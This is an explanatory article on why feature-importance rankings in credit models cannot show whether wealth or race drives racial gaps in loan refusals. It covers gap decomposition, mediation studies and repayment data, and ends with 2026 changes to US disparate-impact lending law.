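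Saarela and Karvanen also explain why measures that hold all the other inputs fixed cannot be interpreted causally for every input at once. In a third hypothetical world, a steady job helps people save, savings reduce the risk of default, and jobs have no other effect. As before, five in six people with steady jobs are high savers, compared with one in six of the others. The default rate is therefore 13.3% with a steady job and 26.7% without one. A steady job halves the risk, but its conditional and drop-column importance are both zero because job status adds no predictive information once the model includes savings.

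If the analyst enters jobs first, jobs explain a variance of 0.0044 and savings add 0.0056, and both figures describe real effects. If savings are entered first, savings explain the whole 0.01 and jobs add nothing. The analyst has to know that jobs lead to savings, and not the reverse, before choosing the order.

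## Claims that wealth explains differences between groups

An importance ranking can't show whether wealth or race explains why lenders refuse one group more often than another, even if the ranking is accurate. An input's importance depends on how much it varies across all applicants, whereas its contribution to the gap in refusals depends on how much its average differs between the groups. So if a forest trained on loan decisions ranks savings and home equity near the top and race near the bottom, it doesn't follow that the gap comes from wealth rather than race.

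### High importance, no contribution to the gap

If a score is 3 × savings + debt burden, and the inputs are independent with a variance of 1 each, the permutation importance of an input is twice its squared coefficient times its variance. The importance is therefore 18 for savings and 2 for debt burden.

The applicants can be divided into two equally large groups with the same average savings. Group A averages +0.5 on debt burden and group B averages −0.5, where lower values mean heavier debts. Group B's average score is one point lower, entirely because of its heavier debts. Savings explain none of the gap, although they have nine times the importance of debt burden.

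If the groups instead had the same average debts and differed by one standard deviation in average savings, group B would score three points lower, and savings would explain the whole gap. The coefficients and variances would not change, so neither would the ranking. For any score that adds up its inputs, the two calculations are:

importance of X = 2 × coefficient² × variance of X

contribution of X to the gap = coefficient × difference between the groups' averages of X

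A low rank for race is equally weak evidence that race doesn't matter. Suppose a group makes up 8% of applicants, and lenders refuse its members more often than other applicants with the same finances, by a margin d. The variance of the yes/no input for race is 0.08 × 0.92, so its importance is 2d² × 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.15d². If d is 10 percentage points, the importance is about 0.0015.

Suppose also that having one standard deviation less in savings raises an applicant's chance of refusal by 10 points, and that the group's average savings are 0.3 standard deviations below everyone else's:

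| Input | Importance | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.020 | 3 points |
| Race | 0.0015 | 10 points |

Savings have about 14 times the importance of race, but the 10-point penalty for race makes up 77% of the 13-point gap. The penalty would have to reach 37 points for race to match savings in the ranking. If the group made up half of all applicants, the same penalty would give race an importance of 0.005, more than three times its current value, even though lenders would treat each member as before.

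These figures assume an accurate permutation ranking. An impurity-based ranking can rank race even lower, because it favours inputs with many distinct values. If the modeller leaves race out, its importance is zero, even if the model reproduces a large racial gap through proxies.

### A forest praised for relying less on race

Agarwal, Muckley and Neelakantan (2023), in *Countering racial discrimination in algorithmic lending*, cited race's low importance in a random forest as a reason to use forests for lending. They predicted refusals among 157,269 New York mortgage applications from the 2017 HMDA data, 8% of them from Black applicants. Their logistic regression and random forest used the same seven yes/no inputs: race, gender, low income, small loan, refinancing, first lien and government insurance.

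In the logistic regression, Black applicants had 43% to 59% higher odds of refusal than White applicants, depending on how the researchers balanced the data. Race received 33% of the total importance in that model and 4% in the random forest, though the figures in their table give about 3% for the forest. They concluded that the forest was "ethically preferable".

They argued that a low importance score for race means little discrimination. They did not say that wealth explains the gap, and they could not have tested that because their data have no savings, home equity, credit score or debt-to-income ratio.

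The importance measure itself is doubtful because positive and negative values cancel. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a Shapley value for each input and each application, added these up with their signs, and only then took the absolute value. If race adds a 10-point penalty for 8% of applicants, it raises the predicted chance of refusal by 9.2 points for each member of that group, compared with the average, and lowers it by 0.8 points for everyone else, so the values sum to zero. Analysts usually average the absolute values instead, which gives 1.5 points here.

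The remainder after the cancelling depends on the sample and on approximation error, and the published figures are erratic. The 33% comes from data that the researchers balanced by discarding most approved applications. When they balanced the data by both discarding approvals and duplicating refusals, the logistic regression's coefficient for race rose from 0.36 to 0.45, but by their figures race's share of importance fell to 17%. They calculated the forest's importances only on the first, smaller sample.

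Agarwal and colleagues also used a second measure, Shapley–Lorenz, based on how far an input spreads the predictions apart. Race scored 8% in the logistic regression and 2% in the forest. In the forest, race ranked sixth of seven by the summed Shapley values and fourth by Shapley–Lorenz, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.14. They took this low correlation as a sign that each measure carries distinct information. It also means that race's rank in the forest depends heavily on the measure used.

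The forest was no more accurate than the other model on the sample that produced the importances, where both had an AUC of 63%. It did better on the two larger balanced samples, with AUCs of 67% against 64% and 66% against 63%.

Another problem is that Agarwal and colleagues define their outcome as a refusal by the lender, but describe their sample as loans that lenders made plus applications "approved but not accepted". In HMDA reporting, the second category means that the lender approved the loan and the applicant did not take it up. If these are the 6% of applications they count as declined, the models predict which applicants turned down a loan.

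Even with a sound measure and a clean outcome, race's share of importance would be a poor ethical criterion. A model without race would meet this criterion because race's share would be zero, yet it could refuse just as many Black applicants by relying on inputs that correlate with race. The study's tables compare the models' accuracy and importances but not the refusal rates each model would produce for Black and White applicants.

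### Dividing a gap into two parts

The standard method for studying a gap compares group averages directly. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a version in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder applied the idea to wages in 1973. For refusals, the analyst fits a separate regression for each group, with an intercept a and a slope b for each input. With savings as the only input, the difference in refusal rates is

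gap = b(A) × (average savings in B − average savings in A) + [a(B) − a(A)] + [b(B) − b(A)] × average savings in B

The first term is the "explained" part, the gap that would remain if the lender responded to everyone's savings as it does to group A's. The rest, the "unexplained" part, covers differences in how the lender treats people with the same savings and everything the regression leaves out.

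The share of a gap in refusal rates that savings explain depends on which group's slope the analyst uses. Suppose one standard deviation more in savings lowers the refusal rate by 10 points in group A and by 4 points in group B, and group B's average savings are half a standard deviation lower. Savings then explain 5 points of the gap with group A's slope and 2 points with group B's. If the whole gap is 10 points, a researcher could report that savings explain half of it or a fifth.

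Agarwal and colleagues fit separate logistic regressions for Black and White applicants. The inputs ranked in the same order in both, which they counted as evidence against a further kind of bias. But the decomposition requires the sizes of the coefficients, which can differ greatly between groups even when the order is the same.

Correlation between wealth variables is less of a problem when explaining a group difference than when ranking variables, as long as the analyst adds the variables' contributions together. One model might give savings and home equity a coefficient of 0.37 each, while another gives savings 0.7 and home equity nothing. If a group is half a standard deviation lower on both, wealth lowers its average score by 0.37 points in the first model and 0.35 in the second. The permutation importance of savings, however, is 0.27 in the first and 0.98 in the second.

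"Explained" is an arithmetic term here, so savings can explain a gap without causing it. This can happen if the slope on savings reflects a steady job that the lender did not record.

### Following a gap through applicants' finances

Causal mediation analysis tries to separate the part of a gap that arises through applicants' finances from the part that would remain if their finances were equal. In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026) applied it to 89,465 applications for conventional home purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022. Lenders refused 17.0% of the 6,744 Black applicants and 9.5% of the 82,721 White applicants.

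The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the chance of refusal from race, the applicant's finances and two characteristics of the neighbourhood. The finances are the debt-to-income ratio, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, income and credit score.
2. Give everyone finances drawn from those of White applicants in similar neighbourhoods, and compare the predicted refusal rates with race set to Black and to White. The difference is the direct effect.
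3. Keep race set to Black, and switch the finances from those of White applicants to those of Black applicants. The change is the indirect effect.

The estimated total effect was 7.9 points, of which 6.1 (77%) were indirect, through finances, and 1.9 (23%) were direct. The debt-to-income ratio accounted for 2.4 points of the indirect effect, credit score for 1.6, income for 1.4 and the loan-to-value ratio for 0.7. The estimate of the direct effect is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 3.6 points.

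Rajamanickam also trained a boosted-tree model on the same data, with race among the inputs, and calculated its Shapley values, a measure of importance. Even in this study, which finds that most of the gap runs through finances, the Shapley values attributed 0.8 points to race, less than half of the direct effect estimated with a method designed for that purpose.

The 77% figure may be biased, because public HMDA data contain no credit scores. Rajamanickam estimated them from the interest rate for approved loans and from the lender's stated reason for refused ones, so the estimates partly reflect the decision they are supposed to explain. Their error is therefore related to the outcome and could bias the indirect share in either direction. Rajamanickam treats it as ordinary measurement error, which is unrelated to the outcome and would make the share too small. The stated reasons also differ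 by race among similar applicants, as Horowitz and colleagues found for debt ratios.

Rajamanickam calls the direct effect a conservative lower bound on discrimination, but it also includes the effect of any unrecorded financial difference between the groups that influences refusals. For example, loan officers see an applicant's savings, but HMDA data do not include them. By Rajamanickam's calculation, an unrecorded factor could account for the entire direct effect if its associations with race and with refusal both reached a risk ratio of 1.68. Savings could plausibly have associations that strong.

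For the same reason, the study cannot show how much of the gap is due to wealth. The only input close to wealth is the loan-to-value ratio, which partly reflects the size of the applicant's down payment. This ratio had the smallest of the four indirect effects.

### Comparing the gaps that two models produce

A lender choosing between models can directly measure how each one affects different groups. Fuster and colleagues did this for US mortgages in *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), comparing default predictions from traditional statistical models and machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simple model of the credit market, the switch also widened the differences in interest rates between groups.

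They considered two explanations for the wider differences between groups. A more flexible model can fit the relationship between inputs and default more closely, and it can infer an excluded characteristic, such as race, from combinations of the remaining inputs. They attributed most of the increase to the closer fit. A lender can therefore widen the gap by predicting more accurately, even if its model does little to reconstruct race.

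Agarwal and colleagues could better address their question by fitting the logistic regression and the forest without race, setting the cutoffs so that both models approve the same number of applicants, and counting the refusals in each group. This would show which model refuses more Black applicants, but not why there is a gap between groups.

### How much income and wealth account for

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit bureau records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. By age 30, 73% of Black individuals had a payment at least 90 days late on their credit report, compared with 36% of White individuals.

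People whose incomes in their twenties were one percentile higher had a late-payment rate 0.35 points lower, and the incomes of Black and White individuals were about 16 percentiles apart on average. Multiplying these figures, the basic decomposition attributes about 5.5 points, or 15%, of the 37-point gap to income. A more flexible version that also accounted for income fluctuations raised the explained share to at most 19%, and adding detailed wealth data from a linked survey raised it to at most 33%.

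Bakker and colleagues estimate that income and wealth together explain at most 10–35% of the differences in repayment between racial groups, parental income levels and hometowns. They consider these figures upper limits because people with higher incomes probably also have other advantages that help them repay, such as relatives who can lend them money, and the regression includes the effect of those advantages in the effect of income. The gaps were similar even among people who continuously earned more than $300,000 a year.

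This doesn't contradict the evidence that a loss of income triggers most mortgage defaults. A cause can account for most defaults within every group and still explain little of the difference between groups. The late payments in this study were also mostly of other kinds, most commonly unpaid phone, television and utility bills that had gone to collection, followed by medical bills.

Wealth seems to matter more in Brookings' *What accounts for gaps in student loan default, and what happens after*, by Judith Scott-Clayton. Among students who entered US colleges in 2003–04 and took out loans, the 12-year default rate was 28 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for White borrowers. Accounting for family and student background cut the gap to 14 points. Also accounting for the amount borrowed, college results, jobs and debt-to-income ratios cut it to 11.

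In the 2016 Survey of Consumer Finances, a Federal Reserve survey of US households, racial differences in loan refusals disappeared in regressions that controlled for credit history, loan type and other financial and demographic variables.

| Data | Outcome | What the analysis accounts for | Share of the racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | Payments at least 90 days late | Income and wealth | At most about a third |
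| Brookings | Student loan default | Family and student background | Half |
| Brookings | Student loan default | Background, borrowing, college results and jobs | 61% |
| Rajamanickam | Mortgage refusal | Debt ratio, loan-to-value ratio, income and imputed credit score | 77% |
| 2016 household survey | Loan refusal | Credit history, loan type, finances and demographics | All |

Much of the variation comes from what the analysts held constant. Credit history consists largely of past missed payments, so analysts who control for it can attribute a gap in refusals to a gap in missed payments, which is the gap that Bakker and colleagues were trying to explain. Lenders could refuse more Black applicants entirely because of their credit histories, even if income and wealth account for only a third of the difference in those histories.

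The half that the Brookings study attributes to family background includes family income, whether the parents owned their home, parents' education, test scores and whether the student had a credit card, so it is not the share explained by wealth alone. The study measures wealth only through rough indicators. Holding everything else constant, students whose parents owned a home were 3 percentage points less likely to default.

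The share of the gap that each group of variables explains also depends on the order in which the groups enter the regression. The type of college, its selectivity and the student's highest qualification explain almost half of the gap if they enter first, but add little if family background is already included, so either group could be said to explain about half.

The studies also cover different populations. Bakker and colleagues studied everyone with a credit record, the Brookings analysis covered people who borrowed for college, and the refusal studies covered people who applied for loans. People who expect a refusal may not apply, so a gap among applicants can be smaller than the gap in the population. The household survey covered only about 6,000 families, so its estimates may also be too imprecise to rule out a gap of a few points.

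In the linked data, among people aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, 61% of Black individuals fell at least 90 days behind on a payment in the next four years, compared with 47% of White individuals. Race therefore carried information about repayment that the score did not, despite its low rank in repayment forests. If a 14-point difference applied to a group forming 8% of borrowers, the permutation importance of race would be only about 0.003, and a modeller could easily conclude, wrongly, that race added nothing to the score.

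### An explained gap may still be unfair

A decomposition cannot show whether a lender's use of wealth is justified. Suppose loan officers raise the chance of refusal by 10 percentage points for each standard deviation decrease in savings, but the effect of savings on repayment justifies only 4. If one group's average savings are half a standard deviation lower than another's, savings explain the entire resulting 5-point gap in refusals, leaving none attributed to race. Yet 3 of those points exist only because the lender gives savings too much weight. An analyst needs repayment data as well as lending decisions to detect this.

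Differences in family income and wealth also need explaining. According to the Brookings analysis, even if they fully explained the gap in default, the gap would be no less of a problem for Black borrowers, who cannot change their family background. Bakker and colleagues compared children who moved at different ages and estimated that childhood exposure to a place causes more than half of the differences in late payments between hometowns, and that adult income accounts for at most a tenth of that effect.

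An unexplained gap does not prove discrimination by the lender either. A parent's credit score alone accounted for about a third of the repayment gaps by race, parental income and hometown, even though it does not measure how lenders treat the child. An analyst without data on parents would have counted that part of the gaps as unexplained.

### Treatment, impact and proxies in US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids US lenders to discriminate on grounds including race, sex, religion, national origin, marital status and age. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group more than others without adequate justification, whatever the lender intended.

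A lender that uses race to score applicants treats them differently because of race, whether race receives 33% of the model's importance or 3%. Neither of Agarwal and colleagues' models could lawfully decide real applications, and the lower figure would not be a legal defence.

From the 1970s until the law changed in 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that the old commentary allowed a challenge to a practice with a disproportionate effect unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. A lender defending its use of a wealth variable such as home equity would have had to show that it helps to predict repayment. The other side could then have offered a model that worked as well with a smaller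 gap between groups. Comparing the models would test that claim, but an importance ranking would not.

The CFPB's April amendments, in force since July 21, removed the effects test and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The new commentary still covers proxies, but only those a lender has "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. Under this reading, a lender violates the Act if it chooses home equity to exclude Black applicants, but not if it does so because home equity predicts repayment, even if home equity also carries a great deal of information about race.

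The bureau argued in its Federal Register notice of the final rule that the Act's text has no language about effects and that the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate impact claims. It also acknowledged that a Senate report accompanying the 1976 version of the Act said courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, adds in its article that regulators from both parties had accepted disparate impact for decades and that courts do not have to follow the bureau's interpretation.

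The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told Congress in its spring 2026 report that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to the law firm Venable's summary, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims by August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) in *American Banker*.

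Disparate-impact claims are still allowed under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, home equity loans and other loans for housing. The Supreme Court allowed them in 2015. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has proposed removing its own disparate-impact regulations, and HUD (2026) said in August that this would leave the interpretation of the Act to the courts. The 2015 decision interprets the Act itself, so it would still apply if HUD withdrew its regulations.

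State law can go further. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes, and some state laws cover credit cards and car loans as well as mortgages. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

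The federal rule may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance is asking a federal court in Washington, D.C., to vacate it. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed another suit in federal court in Boston. Rouzer (2026) announced that suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle as ongoing.

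Under the rules in place after that suit, the same forest could face different legal tests depending on the loan. If a lender used it to score mortgage applicants on savings and refused far more Black applicants, those applicants could bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act without proving intent. If the lender scored credit card applicants the same way, they would need to prove intent, rely on a state law, or persuade a court that the bureau has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.
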